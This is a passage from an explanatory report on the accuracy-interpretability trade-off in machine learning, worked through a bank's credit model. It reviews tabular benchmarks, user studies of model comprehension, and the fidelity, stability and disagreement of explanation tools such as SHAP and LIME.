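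The choice among readable models can matter too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets:

- On the 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) did best. Plain linear models were near the bottom.
- On the 79 datasets with two classes, such as "repays" and "defaults", explainable boosting machines had only a slight lead. Most of the other methods had heavily overlapping scores, though naive Bayes did poorly.

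A bank that chose a plain linear model could therefore lose more accuracy when predicting the size of a loss than when predicting whether a borrower will default. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy the bank would lose by ruling them out.

The strongest black boxes have also changed since Rudin wrote. TabPFN and similar models are neural networks that researchers have trained in advance, often on artificial datasets. Given the bank's past applications and their outcomes, such a model predicts the outcomes of new applications without further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard for tabular data with 16 models and 51 datasets. By November 2026 the leaderboard had 109 entries (*Seldon TFM family*, 2026), and pretrained models held the top places.

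A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets and tests models on some of them with data from a later period than the training data, as a bank would. The table shows five of its 41 entries, taken from the full results in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). CatBoost produces boosted trees. As in chess, a model with an Elo rating 400 points above another's should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. "Room for improvement" is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the model's, averaged across datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) calls this measure "improvability".

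| Model | Elo, classification | Room for improvement | Elo, regression | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,405 | 9.7% | 1,498 | 3.5% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,377 | 13.3% | 1,383 | 5.9% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,158 | 20.8% | 1,162 | 9.3% |
| Random forest, tuned | 940 | 28.1% | 917 | 14.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | 918 | 32.2% | 741 | 25.3% |

In classification, CatBoost's 240-point lead over the linear model means that it should win on about 80% of datasets. The random forest should beat the linear model on only 53%. This near tie doesn't fit the falling curve, because the ICO rates random forests very low for interpretability and linear regression high. In regression, though, the linear model is clearly last.

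Elo ratings ignore the margin of each win, so a model that always wins by a negligible amount can have a large lead. The improvement column does measure margins, but it exaggerates what a team could gain because it compares each model with whichever of the 41 entries turned out best on each dataset. Even Kumo-Tabular has 9.7% room for improvement in classification by this measure.

Linear models are the only readable family among the 41 entries, so the table may overstate the accuracy loss for a bank that would accept an additive model. But Kumo-Tabular's lead over CatBoost in classification (247 points) is about as large as CatBoost's lead over the linear model, so a bank that compares its readable model only with boosted trees may underestimate the loss. Rudin suggests defining the Rashomon set relative to the accuracy of boosted trees, but if a more accurate pretrained model becomes the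 reference, some simple models no longer qualify.

Other comparisons report differences in score between models. Several use AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

- For predicting loan defaults, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets.
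- *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of pretrained models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy.
- The research firm AIMultiple ran its own test on datasets of up to 1,000 rows. With purely numerical features, logistic regression had an average AUC of 91.2%, compared with 93.7% for the best pretrained model. When the data also included categories, logistic regression managed only 77.5%.

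Loan applications contain categories such as occupation, so the bank shouldn't count on the smaller gap. But this is only one firm's test, and the way the firm converted categories into numbers may have affected the result.

None of these benchmarks settles whether Rudin is right, because her claim is about data that a team has improved over several rounds, using what it learned from earlier models. Erickson and colleagues tested models without added feature engineering and acknowledge that this could change the ranking.

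### Images, text and speech

Interpretable model families are not serious candidates for images, text or speech. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, for example, contains 150,528 numbers. A logistic regression gives each number a fixed weight, so if a bird moves slightly to the left, different weights apply to it. A deep network learns features that it can detect in different places.

Crook and colleagues argue that people often know which features are useful but can't express them in terms of pixels. Almost anyone can recognise a bird's head, but writing a rule to identify one is very hard. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for images and language without achieving adequate performance. Crook and colleagues take this as evidence that simple models can't capture some patterns.

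Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but argues that networks can still be partly interpretable. In her example, a network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the weighted similarities. So far, these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. The comparisons are part of the calculation, not a post-hoc explanation, but they don't show how the earlier layers calculate that two heads are similar.

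*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites several other vision networks that gained interpretability without losing accuracy. All of them are neural networks, so a requirement that excludes neural networks would rule them out. A team working with images would do better to specify what people must be able to see in the model.

### Time as part of the trade-off

Crook and colleagues think both sides misdescribe the trade-off because they leave out development time. With a fixed amount of time, a team may have to choose between performance and explainability, but with more time it may be able to improve both. For example, the bank's logistic regression might be four points less accurate than its boosted ensemble after a week, but only one point less accurate after two months of work on the features.

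The bank could also spend those two months studying the ensemble and improving its explanations. Crook and colleagues criticise Rudin for allowing time to improve readable models but not to explain black boxes. The criticism is fair if the requirement is explainability in the broad sense. But if the bank needs a model people can understand from its own form, two months of work on explanations won't help.

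Their paper illustrates the idea with a three-dimensional surface that isn't based on data, like DARPA's curve, though they do label it "idealized". The paper is more useful when it advises teams to consider their expertise and tools, their time and budget, the nature of their data, and how much performance matters relative to explainability. *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, based on interviews with twenty finance professionals, adds regulation and response time to the list.

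### What an average says about one dataset

The average accuracy gap across benchmark datasets gives the bank a reasonable first guess, but the gap on the bank's own data could be very different. An average gap of two points could mean two points on every dataset, or twenty points on one dataset in ten and none on the rest.

Attempts to predict the bank's gap from properties of its data, such as the number of records or features, haven't worked well so far. In one test in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), a prediction that used 277 dataset properties picked the better of two kinds of model on 39 of 51 datasets, while a prediction that ignored them was right on 40. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also found that dataset properties gave little useful guidance for classification, although they helped in regression. The bank's problem is classification,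 so it needs to train both kinds of model and compare them.

### Measuring the gap

The finance data scientist who constrained models to make them explainable gave no figure for the lost predictive power. The bank could obtain one as follows:

1. *Set the limit first.* Before training anything, the bank writes down how it will measure performance and how large a gap it will accept. For E2, the loan officers' requirement, this was three percentage points of accuracy.
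2. *Set aside test data.* The bank keeps its most recent loans for the final comparison. It uses only older loans to choose each model's settings, because choosing them on the test data would make the results look too good. Cross-validation within the older loans, which rotates the part used for checking, is more reliable than a single split.
3. *Train both kinds of model.* The readable candidates could be a logistic regression with at most 12 weights and an explainable boosting machine. The flexible ones could be a boosted ensemble and a pretrained model. Each gets a comparable amount of tuning.
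4. *Measure the gap and its uncertainty.* The bank selects one model of each kind using the older loans, then runs both on the same test applicants.
5. *Apply the limit.* If the whole uncertainty range is below the limit, the bank uses the readable model. If the whole range is above it, the bank uses the flexible one. If the range includes the limit, the bank collects more data or follows a default that it chose in step 1.

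Suppose that, out of 10,000 test applicants, only the flexible model is right for 500 and only the readable model is right for 300. The accuracy gap is (500 − 300)/10,000, or 2 percentage points. Its standard error is roughly √(500 + 300)/10,000, or 0.28 points, which gives a 95% range of about 1.4 to 2.6 points. The whole range is below the three-point limit, so the bank uses the readable model. With 1,000 applicants and the same proportions, the range would be about 0.2 to 3.8 points, and the test would not show whether the gap is below the limit.

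This range reflects only the chance involved in which applicants are in the test. Training also involves chance, so the bank should repeat it with different random seeds. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is a good example of how to report the results. Across 49 datasets and ten seeds, it gives TabPFN's average lead over boosted trees as 0.026, with a 95% range of 0.010 to 0.047. Even with repeated training, the bank can't be certain how accurate either model is for applicants it didn't approve, because it knows who repaid only among those it did.

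The bank can also compare more than two models. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider and Thomas tune models for performance while also limiting the number of features, the interactions between them and the effects that change direction. The bank could use the resulting range of models to plot the trade-off between performance and interpretability on its own data. Rudin describes setting the trade-off in advance by adding a penalty for model size to the training error, much as Lasso does for weights. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, a rule is added only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

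Even when interpretability is mandatory, the bank should measure the accuracy gap between interpretable models and the alternatives, and set a minimum accuracy for any model it uses. If the only interpretable model falls below that minimum, the two requirements conflict, and the bank has to change one of them or keep making the decisions without a model.

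## Experiments on whether people understand models rated interpretable

If the bank gives up accuracy for a readable model, it needs to know whether its staff and customers can understand that model. Rating tables and complexity theorems can't establish this, but experiments can. Researchers have measured three different outcomes:

- *Reported understanding.* People say that they understand the model, or rate its explanation as good.
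- *Prediction.* People can work out what the model will do in a given case.
- *Better decisions.* People decide better with the model than without it, which includes overruling it when it is wrong.

A requirement that loan officers "understand" the credit model could mean any of these, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### How medical students rated five kinds of model

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, tested whether accuracy falls as explainability rises. They trained five kinds of model on two medical datasets. HEART, used to detect heart disease, has 303 patients with 13 features each, and BRAIN, used to detect tumours, has 3,762 MRI images.

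One hundred participants, recruited online as medical students, rated the HEART models, and 101 others rated the BRAIN models. For each model, they saw a picture of how it had reached particular predictions and rated the explanation from 1 to 7. The neural network had no picture because it has no explanation of its own. Participants did not see the accuracy figures.

| Model | HEART: accuracy | HEART: median rating | BRAIN: accuracy | BRAIN: median rating |
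|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

Published versions of the curve rank linear regression first for explainability, followed by trees, support vector machines, ensembles and neural networks. The students' ratings instead fell into three groups, with trees and random forests highest, linear regression and support vector machines in the middle, and the neural network lowest. The kind of model accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings on each dataset.

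On more complex data, the models differed more in accuracy and less in their ratings. On HEART, the network was only two points more accurate than the next best model, and the tree's median rating was four points higher than the network's. On BRAIN, the network was 23 points more accurate than the next best model, and the tree's median rating was two points higher than the network's. A team working with images would therefore lose more accuracy by choosing a tree, and gain less in ratings.

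An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), used four datasets and covered low-stakes and high-stakes applications. It also found that users' ratings didn't follow the gradual curve and the results depended on the application.

The ratings may reflect the pictures participants saw more than the models. Each random forest had 100 trees, but participants didn't see them all, and Herm and colleagues suspect that this is why random forests were rated well. They attribute the similar ratings of linear regression and support vector machines to both having a weight for each feature, but they used a nonlinear support vector machine, which has no such weights.

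The BRAIN results are stranger because the tree's explanation was rated 4 even though the tree was only slightly more accurate than always answering "no tumour", which would be right for about 55% of the images. The linear regression was less accurate than that. Herm and colleagues advise teams to discard any model that misses the required performance before considering explanations, so a hospital following this advice would never have shown some of these models to users.

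In a second experiment, 98 participants rated different explanations of the same BRAIN network:

| Explanation | What participants saw | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Why | The parts of this image that mattered for the prediction | 6 |
| What else | Similar images and their predictions | 6 |
| Why not | The parts of this image that did not matter | 5 |
| How to | How changes to the image would change the prediction | 4 |
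| How | The areas that matter to the model in general | 3 |
| None | The prediction alone | 2 |

The type of explanation accounted for 42% of the variation in ratings. With a good picture, the network's rating rose from 2 to 6, higher than the tree's rating for the same images in the first experiment. People clearly preferred local explanations to global ones. But Herm and colleagues set out to measure preference regardless of whether an explanation was correct, and didn't test whether any explanation helped people do a task.

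### Working a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* by asking 1,000 online participants to work out the outputs of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried. The models had two to five inputs with names like *a* and *b*, so general knowledge was no help. Participants saw the tree as a flowchart and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for each step.

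Participants then saw a slightly different input and had to give the new output without redoing the worksheet. Guessing would give the right answer half the time on each task.

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Participants' accuracy ranked the models in the same order as the usual interpretability ratings, but it was low. More than a third of participants got the wrong output for a logistic regression with at most five weights. They were more accurate with it than with the neural network on the original input, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though some people took more than half an hour to work through the network.

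The worksheet may be partly to blame. People had to put their total *t* into the formula 1/(1 + 2.7⁻ᵗ) and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. This is the same as checking whether *t* is at least zero, so a points-based scorecard would have let them skip the formula, which was the hardest step.

Slack and colleagues counted a model as locally interpretable if people did significantly better than chance on both tasks. With 930 participants, about 55% correct would have been enough. That is a reasonable scientific test, but a bank shouldn't use it as a pass mark.

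### What slows people down

Size isn't the only source of difficulty. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of rules about the meals or medicines that suited imaginary aliens, and varied one kind of complexity at a time. They compared how long people took to answer correctly:

- Each newly defined concept, such as a name for a combination of conditions, added about six seconds.
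- Each extra line added about one second, and each extra item in a rule's conclusion about two. These effects were significant in only one of the two settings.
- Repeating a condition in more of the rules made no significant difference.

People were also about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when the rules named the combination and defined it separately. None of this clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. Only 367 of the 900 recruits qualified for the analysis. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task.

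A limit of 12 weights wouldn't account for how hard each feature is to understand. Applicants may find one engineered feature, such as card spending relative to its two-year average, harder to follow than several familiar ones.

The format of a model also affects how well people can use it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), people solved problems more accurately, faster and with more confidence with decision tables than with trees or rules. A decision table is a grid that gives the outcome for each combination of conditions. Software can rewrite a small tree as a table with the same predictions, so the bank could try a table without changing its model.

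Models of the same kind can also differ in how quickly people understand and apply them. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) introduced a rule-learning method and tested it on 70 undergraduates, using credit-card data. The students took less than half as long to understand and apply its rules as they did with rules from two other rule-learning methods.

Additive models usually show the joint effect of two interacting features as a heatmap. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes drawing separate curves instead. For example, the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals has one curve for working days and another for days off. Participants in a 25-person study answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heatmaps.

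In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) used 144 plots and 57 participants and found that the number of peaks and troughs in a curve helped predict the mental effort people reported. A team could use this count to choose between models, because additive models with similar accuracy can have quite different curves (*Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, 2025). But a smoother curve might hide a real jump in risk.

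### When the subject is familiar

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found no clear advantage for readable models when participants knew something about the topic. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. The models predicted whether a student would fail or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one readable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one random forest, with or without a SHAP chart.

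Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house, and name the feature that most influenced its predictions overall. There was no significant difference between readable models and forests on either task, and participants found the readable models more confusing. The two groups may still differ, because with about 160 answers for each group in each subject area, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

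Bell's results probably conflict with those of Slack and colleagues because Bell's participants could often guess the model's output without understanding the model. They all saw a list of how important each feature was to the model, and a teacher, for example, knows that a student who has failed before is likely to fail again. In education, people did best with the random forest that had no SHAP chart, which gave them the least information. Bell and colleagues think the extra information overloaded people, and both explanations could be right.

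Trees did worst when people had to name the most important feature. Many participants picked the question at the top of the tree or one at the bottom, although the instructions told them which features mattered most. Linear regression was among the best on this task, but people did relatively badly at using its formula to predict a single case. The complexity results point the other way, since they make linear models easiest to explain for one applicant and trees easiest to explain as a whole. The questions were different, but a bank shouldn't assume that what is easy for software is easy for people. (Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some participants misread the feature task and named the feature that mattered most for the individual student or house.)

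### Noticing when the model is wrong

For loan officers, noticing a bad score probably matters most. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on whether people notice a model's mistakes.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features or all eight. Some people saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were almost always the same in every version. After some practice, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

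People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions than everyone else, by about 0.9 standard deviations judging from the test statistics. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people using it.

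One apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that guessing the model's prediction first had anchored them to a high number. The other two experiments fit this account:

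- In one, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model. Those who later saw the weights were then no worse at correcting the errors.
- In the other, with 800 people, nobody had to guess the model's prediction. Seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting errors, but a warning that the apartment was unusual largely removed the disadvantage.

This is a problem for E2, which tests whether loan officers notice planted typing errors. Typing errors often produce odd combinations, and a screen full of weights could make officers worse at spotting them. The version with eight visible weights also led to the worst estimates on ordinary apartments, and the bank suggested a limit of 12. It seems sensible to show officers the score only after they have made their own judgement, as the Norwegian hospital did with its clinicians.

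The researchers used the same weights to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. Visible weights could therefore help the bank's auditors with E3 even if they hinder the loan officers.

Explanations also take time to read. In a clinical study, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with one that combined text and pictures. They did not spend more time on cases where the explanation was wrong, so they may not have noticed the errors.

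### Confident misreadings

The apartment experiments also show that people's confidence in a model can differ from how closely they follow it. In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature black box (by 0.25 on a five-point scale), but they didn't follow it any more closely.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) found a similar disagreement in earlier research. Studies that measured accuracy and response time tended to favour smaller models, but a study that asked people how understandable the models seemed favoured larger ones. Lage and colleagues, however, found that difficulty ratings broadly matched response times. They note that participants earned a higher hourly rate by answering faster, and might have liked the quick questions for that reason.

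*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues) tested whether people know what an explanation leaves out. Its 200 online participants saw four kinds of explanation for a decision tree or a logistic regression. For each explanation, they judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it didn't.

Charts of feature importance and pictures of the model's decision boundary were the easiest explanations to understand, but also the most likely to mislead, because people drew unsupported conclusions from them. Participants who did so were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

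Suppose the bank's letter says the applicant would have got the loan if her credit utilisation had been 20 points lower. This describes one change that would have been enough, and doesn't show how important other factors are, but she might conclude that utilisation matters more than anything else in the model. The fifty-reader test for E1 wouldn't catch this mistake. To catch it, the bank could add two or three plausible statements that the letter doesn't support, and require most readers to answer "the letter doesn't say".

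### What a family rating leaves out

It is hard to give decision trees a single explainability rating, because they ranked first when people traced one case by hand and last when people had to name the most important feature. The apartment experiments are a bigger problem for rating tables. Results for the same regression with the same two features differed depending on whether people could see its weights, which no rating of linear regression could have predicted.

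A rating could still be useful if it specified the user, the task and the display, for example "lay people, predicting one output, from a flowchart with at most ten questions". A team that found such a rating for its own situation could reasonably use it to shortlist models, but would need to run its own test before making the final choice.

### A user test for the loan officers

E2 still has no limit on false alarms, and officers might find the planted errors from the application form alone. The following version, with illustrative numbers, deals with both problems.

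- *Task:* each officer reviews 60 past applications, 30 with the display of factors and 30 with only the score. Each set contains ten applications with a typing error that changed the score. The officer either accepts each score or queries it.
- *Sample:* 32 loan officers who had no part in designing the display, some of them new to the job. Half start with the display and half without it.
- *Threshold:* with the display, officers catch at least eight of the ten errors on average, and at least one more than they catch without it. On average, they query no more than two of the 20 correct scores.

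If the benefit of the display varies between officers with a standard deviation of two errors, the average over 32 officers has a standard error of 2/√32, or about 0.35. A display that helps officers catch 1.3 more errors on average would then meet the "one more" condition about 80% of the time, and a useless one almost never would. A display with a true benefit of exactly one error would meet it only half the time, so the bank should aim for a true benefit above one error.

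Using separate groups with and without the display would take about 128 loan officers for the same precision, more than many banks have. Having every officer do both takes fewer people, but those who start with the display may do better afterwards without it, which would make the display look less useful than it is. In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had practised with the two-feature model seemed to learn its weights and use them in their own estimates.

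At two minutes per application, plus half an hour of training, each officer needs two and a half hours. That is 80 hours in total, or $4,000 at $50 an hour. Somebody also has to prepare the applications, which might take a week. This pays for testing one display of one model, so comparing a logistic regression with a boosted ensemble would cost about twice as much.

Slack and colleagues paid their participants $3.50 each, so a thousand crowd workers cost them less than 32 loan officers would cost the bank. But crowd workers typically spend a few minutes with a small model they have never seen before, and their answers have no consequences. Loan officers would see the bank's scores every day for years. Short experiments can't show whether the officers would learn where the model tends to go wrong or stop checking it.

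Crowd workers are more useful for weeding out bad displays. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) scores a model by how quickly people can predict its output. The score is a maximum time minus the average time people take, or zero if they take longer than the maximum. With a maximum of 60 seconds, a model that takes people 45 seconds on average scores 15. The formula doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so the bank should also set a minimum accuracy. It could then have its loan officers test only the one or two displays that do best.

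## Whether added explanation tools can satisfy the requirement

The bank can apply the loan officers' test to any display of factors, including one that a separate tool produces for a boosted ensemble or a neural network. If such displays and letters pass the bank's tests, an unreadable model can meet the requirement, so the bank has no reason to exclude it in advance. Whether they pass depends on what the tools calculate and how closely that matches the model.

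### SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals

Suppose a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and one woman's at 34%. She has high credit utilisation and a short employment history. SHAP starts from what the model would predict on average with only some of her details filled in:

| Details filled in | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| High utilisation | 20% |
| Short employment | 14% |
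| Both | 34% |

If utilisation comes first, it adds 10 points, and employment then adds 14. In the other order, employment adds 4 points and utilisation then adds 20. SHAP averages the two orders, giving utilisation (10 + 20)/2 = 15 points and employment (14 + 4)/2 = 9. Together they account for the 24 points between 10% and 34%.

Twenty features have more than a million combinations (2²⁰), so the general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, works from a sample of them, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values. The bank also chooses the starting point. If it started from applicants who only just passed instead of all applicants, different factors might rank highest, just as the top factors differed between the two comparison groups under Regulation B.

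LIME fits a small linear model to altered copies of the applicant and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation. It weights each copy by e^(−*d*²/*σ*²), where *d* is the copy's distance from the applicant. Somebody has to choose *σ*, which sets how local the explanation is. At distance 2, a copy has about 2% of the weight of a copy identical to the applicant if *σ* is 1, and 37% if *σ* is 2.

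A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the application that would reverse the decision, such as the 20-point drop in credit utilisation. There are usually several, so the bank also has to decide which to mention.

### Properties a computer can check

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collected the formulas researchers use to assess explanations and sorted almost all of them into four groups. Three of these cover fidelity, stability under small changes to the input (which they call robustness), and sparsity (which they call compactness). Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, proposed that every explanation method come with a sheet describing its properties, including some that only users can judge. They advised stating whether each entry describes the method in theory or a particular implementation, because an implementation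 can lose properties that the theory guarantees.

**Fidelity.** Some explanations are themselves small models that make predictions, as LIME's are. For these, fidelity is a matter of comparing two outputs. If *f* is the bank's model, *g* the explanation and *L* a measure of the difference between them, the average error over *n* applicants is

*(1/n) Σ L(f(x), g(x))*

A list of contributions makes no predictions, so the bank has to test it by removing factors. Two quantities are useful:

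- *|f(x) − f(x without the named factors)|*, which should be large if the named factors matter;
- *|f(x) − f(x with only the named factors)|*, which should be small if nothing important is missing.

If the bank's letter named only utilisation, the first would be 34 − 14 = 20 points and the second 34 − 20 = 14. Utilisation clearly matters, but the letter would leave out a lot. SHAP's contributions always add up to the right total, but this is weak evidence of fidelity, because 4 points for utilisation and 20 for employment would also add up to 24.

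Sokol and Flach divide fidelity into soundness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model, and completeness, which is how well it applies to similar cases. The explanation "Refused because utilisation was above 80%" might be sound for one applicant but incomplete if many others with the same utilisation got loans.

**Stability.** Let *E(x)* be the list of contributions for applicant *x*. One of the definitions that Subhash and colleagues collected requires that

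*‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ λ*

for every *x′* within a chosen distance of *x*. In words, a small change in the application may change the explanation by at most *λ* times as much. This can conflict with fidelity. If the model adds ten points of risk as soon as utilisation passes 80%, an accurate explanation has to jump there too. A letter that gave everyone the same three reasons would be perfectly stable. Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend maximising stability only as far as fidelity allows.

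Sokol and Flach use "stable" differently, to mean that a tool gives the same explanation when run twice on the same input. LIME can fail this test because it generates its altered copies of the input at random. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP across repeated runs.

*Requirements Modeling and Elicitation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based on i\**, by Navarro, Lavalle and colleagues, presents a requirements notation that includes both ideas and a third, separability, which requires different cases to have different explanations. The bank should leave out separability, because two applicants with the same three problems ought to get the same three reasons.

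The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of factors with a non-zero contribution. Another is the smallest number of factors that keeps the prediction error within a set tolerance. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained an ensemble on 32,581 loan applications and calculated SHAP values for 100 of its predictions. On average, an applicant's four largest contributions made up 72% of the total, ignoring signs. A letter listing three factors would therefore omit, on average, more than a quarter of that total.

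These checks are easy to run, but *A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) points out that computed measures can't fully cover what users need. Its system chooses between tools by asking users to rate their trust and satisfaction. But users can be satisfied with a false explanation, so the bank needs both a computed check of fidelity and a test with readers.

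### A fidelity criterion for the refusal letter

E1 still needs a separate fidelity requirement. The following criterion, with illustrative numbers, supplies one:

1. Take 500 past refusals and the three factors that each letter names.
2. Replace the applicant's values for those three factors with the values of someone who only just passed, and rerun the model. Repeat this with 100 such people and record the average rise in score, *G*.
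3. Do the same for every possible set of three factors. With 12 factors there are 220 sets. Call the largest average rise *B*.
4. A letter passes if *G* ≥ 0.9 × *B*. The system meets the requirement if at least 95% of letters pass.

This takes 500 × 220 × 100 = 11 million runs of the model, which usually takes minutes for a boosted ensemble. It also defines "lowered her score most", one of the ambiguities in E1. If 485 of the 500 letters pass, the pass rate is 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 95.5% to 98.5%.

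An overall rate can hide a problem with one group of applicants. The 485 could consist of 441 out of 450 letters to one group (98%) and 44 out of 50 to another (88%). Homogeneity, the fourth group of properties in the synthesis by Subhash and colleagues, is about such differences. The bank could require 95% in each group of applicants, but it would need more than 50 letters for the smaller group to measure that group's rate properly.

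A bank that can run this test could also use it to write the letters, which would make SHAP and LIME unnecessary. Finding the best three factors for one applicant takes 22,000 runs.

### When tools disagree

Many data scientists run several explanation tools on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. The researchers then compared six tools on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted criminal reoffending, ten of the 15 pairs of tools ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with more features.

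Disagreement varies greatly with the data and the tools. The table also includes a result from Pratama and Tseng, who compared overall rankings of features rather than explanations of single predictions. The tools Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad measure how fast a network's output changes with each input.

| Data | Tools | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (Krishna and colleagues) | Most pairs of the six | Fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position |
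| Photographs divided into regions (Krishna and colleagues) | LIME and KernelSHAP | 95% of the top regions in common |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel (Krishna and colleagues) | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001, where 1 is perfect agreement |
| Loan applications (Pratama and Tseng) | SHAP and LIME | Eight of the top ten features in common, but only one of the top three |

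The last row matters most for a letter with three reasons. LIME's top feature overall was only eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the tools is wrong, because they answer different questions. In a linear model, SHAP gives feature *j* a contribution of

*wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ)*

where *wⱼ* is its weight. For an applicant with an average income, that is zero. A tool that measures how fast the output changes would report the weight itself, which could be the largest in the model. Income did nothing to set this applicant apart from the average, but a change in income would move her score a lot. Both statements are true, and a requirement for "the most important factors" doesn't specify which one the bank wants.

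Under the formula, even the simplest linear model has income lowering the risk for high earners and raising it for low earners. This also casts doubt on one of Pratama and Tseng's warnings. They found that income raised the risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest, and treated this as a sign of instability.

*XALIGN* (2026) recommends treating agreement between tools as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Comparing tools is a reasonable way to catch problems, since disagreement may point to interactions between features or to a region with little data. Agreement is weaker as proof, because tools with the same assumption can share the same error. Practitioners currently have few better methods. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 14 people who had encountered disagreements between tools at work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as preferring the better-documented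 tool, and another five had no way to resolve the disagreements. Only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. The criterion for E1 includes such a measurement, which would let the bank choose between SHAP and LIME based on the results.

Preparing the data differently can also change an explanation. Patel converted age from an exact number into bands while keeping the classifier fixed. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the conditions, the SHAP values changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of features hardly changed, and the top three were unaffected. Such a change might therefore alter the lengths of the bars on a loan officer's chart without affecting a letter that lists three factors.

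### One tool, several models

A team can also get different explanations by changing the model and keeping SHAP. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP explanations only for cases where all five models made the same prediction. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. In 77% of all comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed.

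The study used TreeSHAP for the ensembles and KernelSHAP for the regression, so the difference in tools may account for part of the gap. But some gap is to be expected anyway, because a tree can use a short employment history only when debt is high, whereas a plain linear model adds the same amount for it every time. The two models may therefore refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and accurate refusal letters would then differ.

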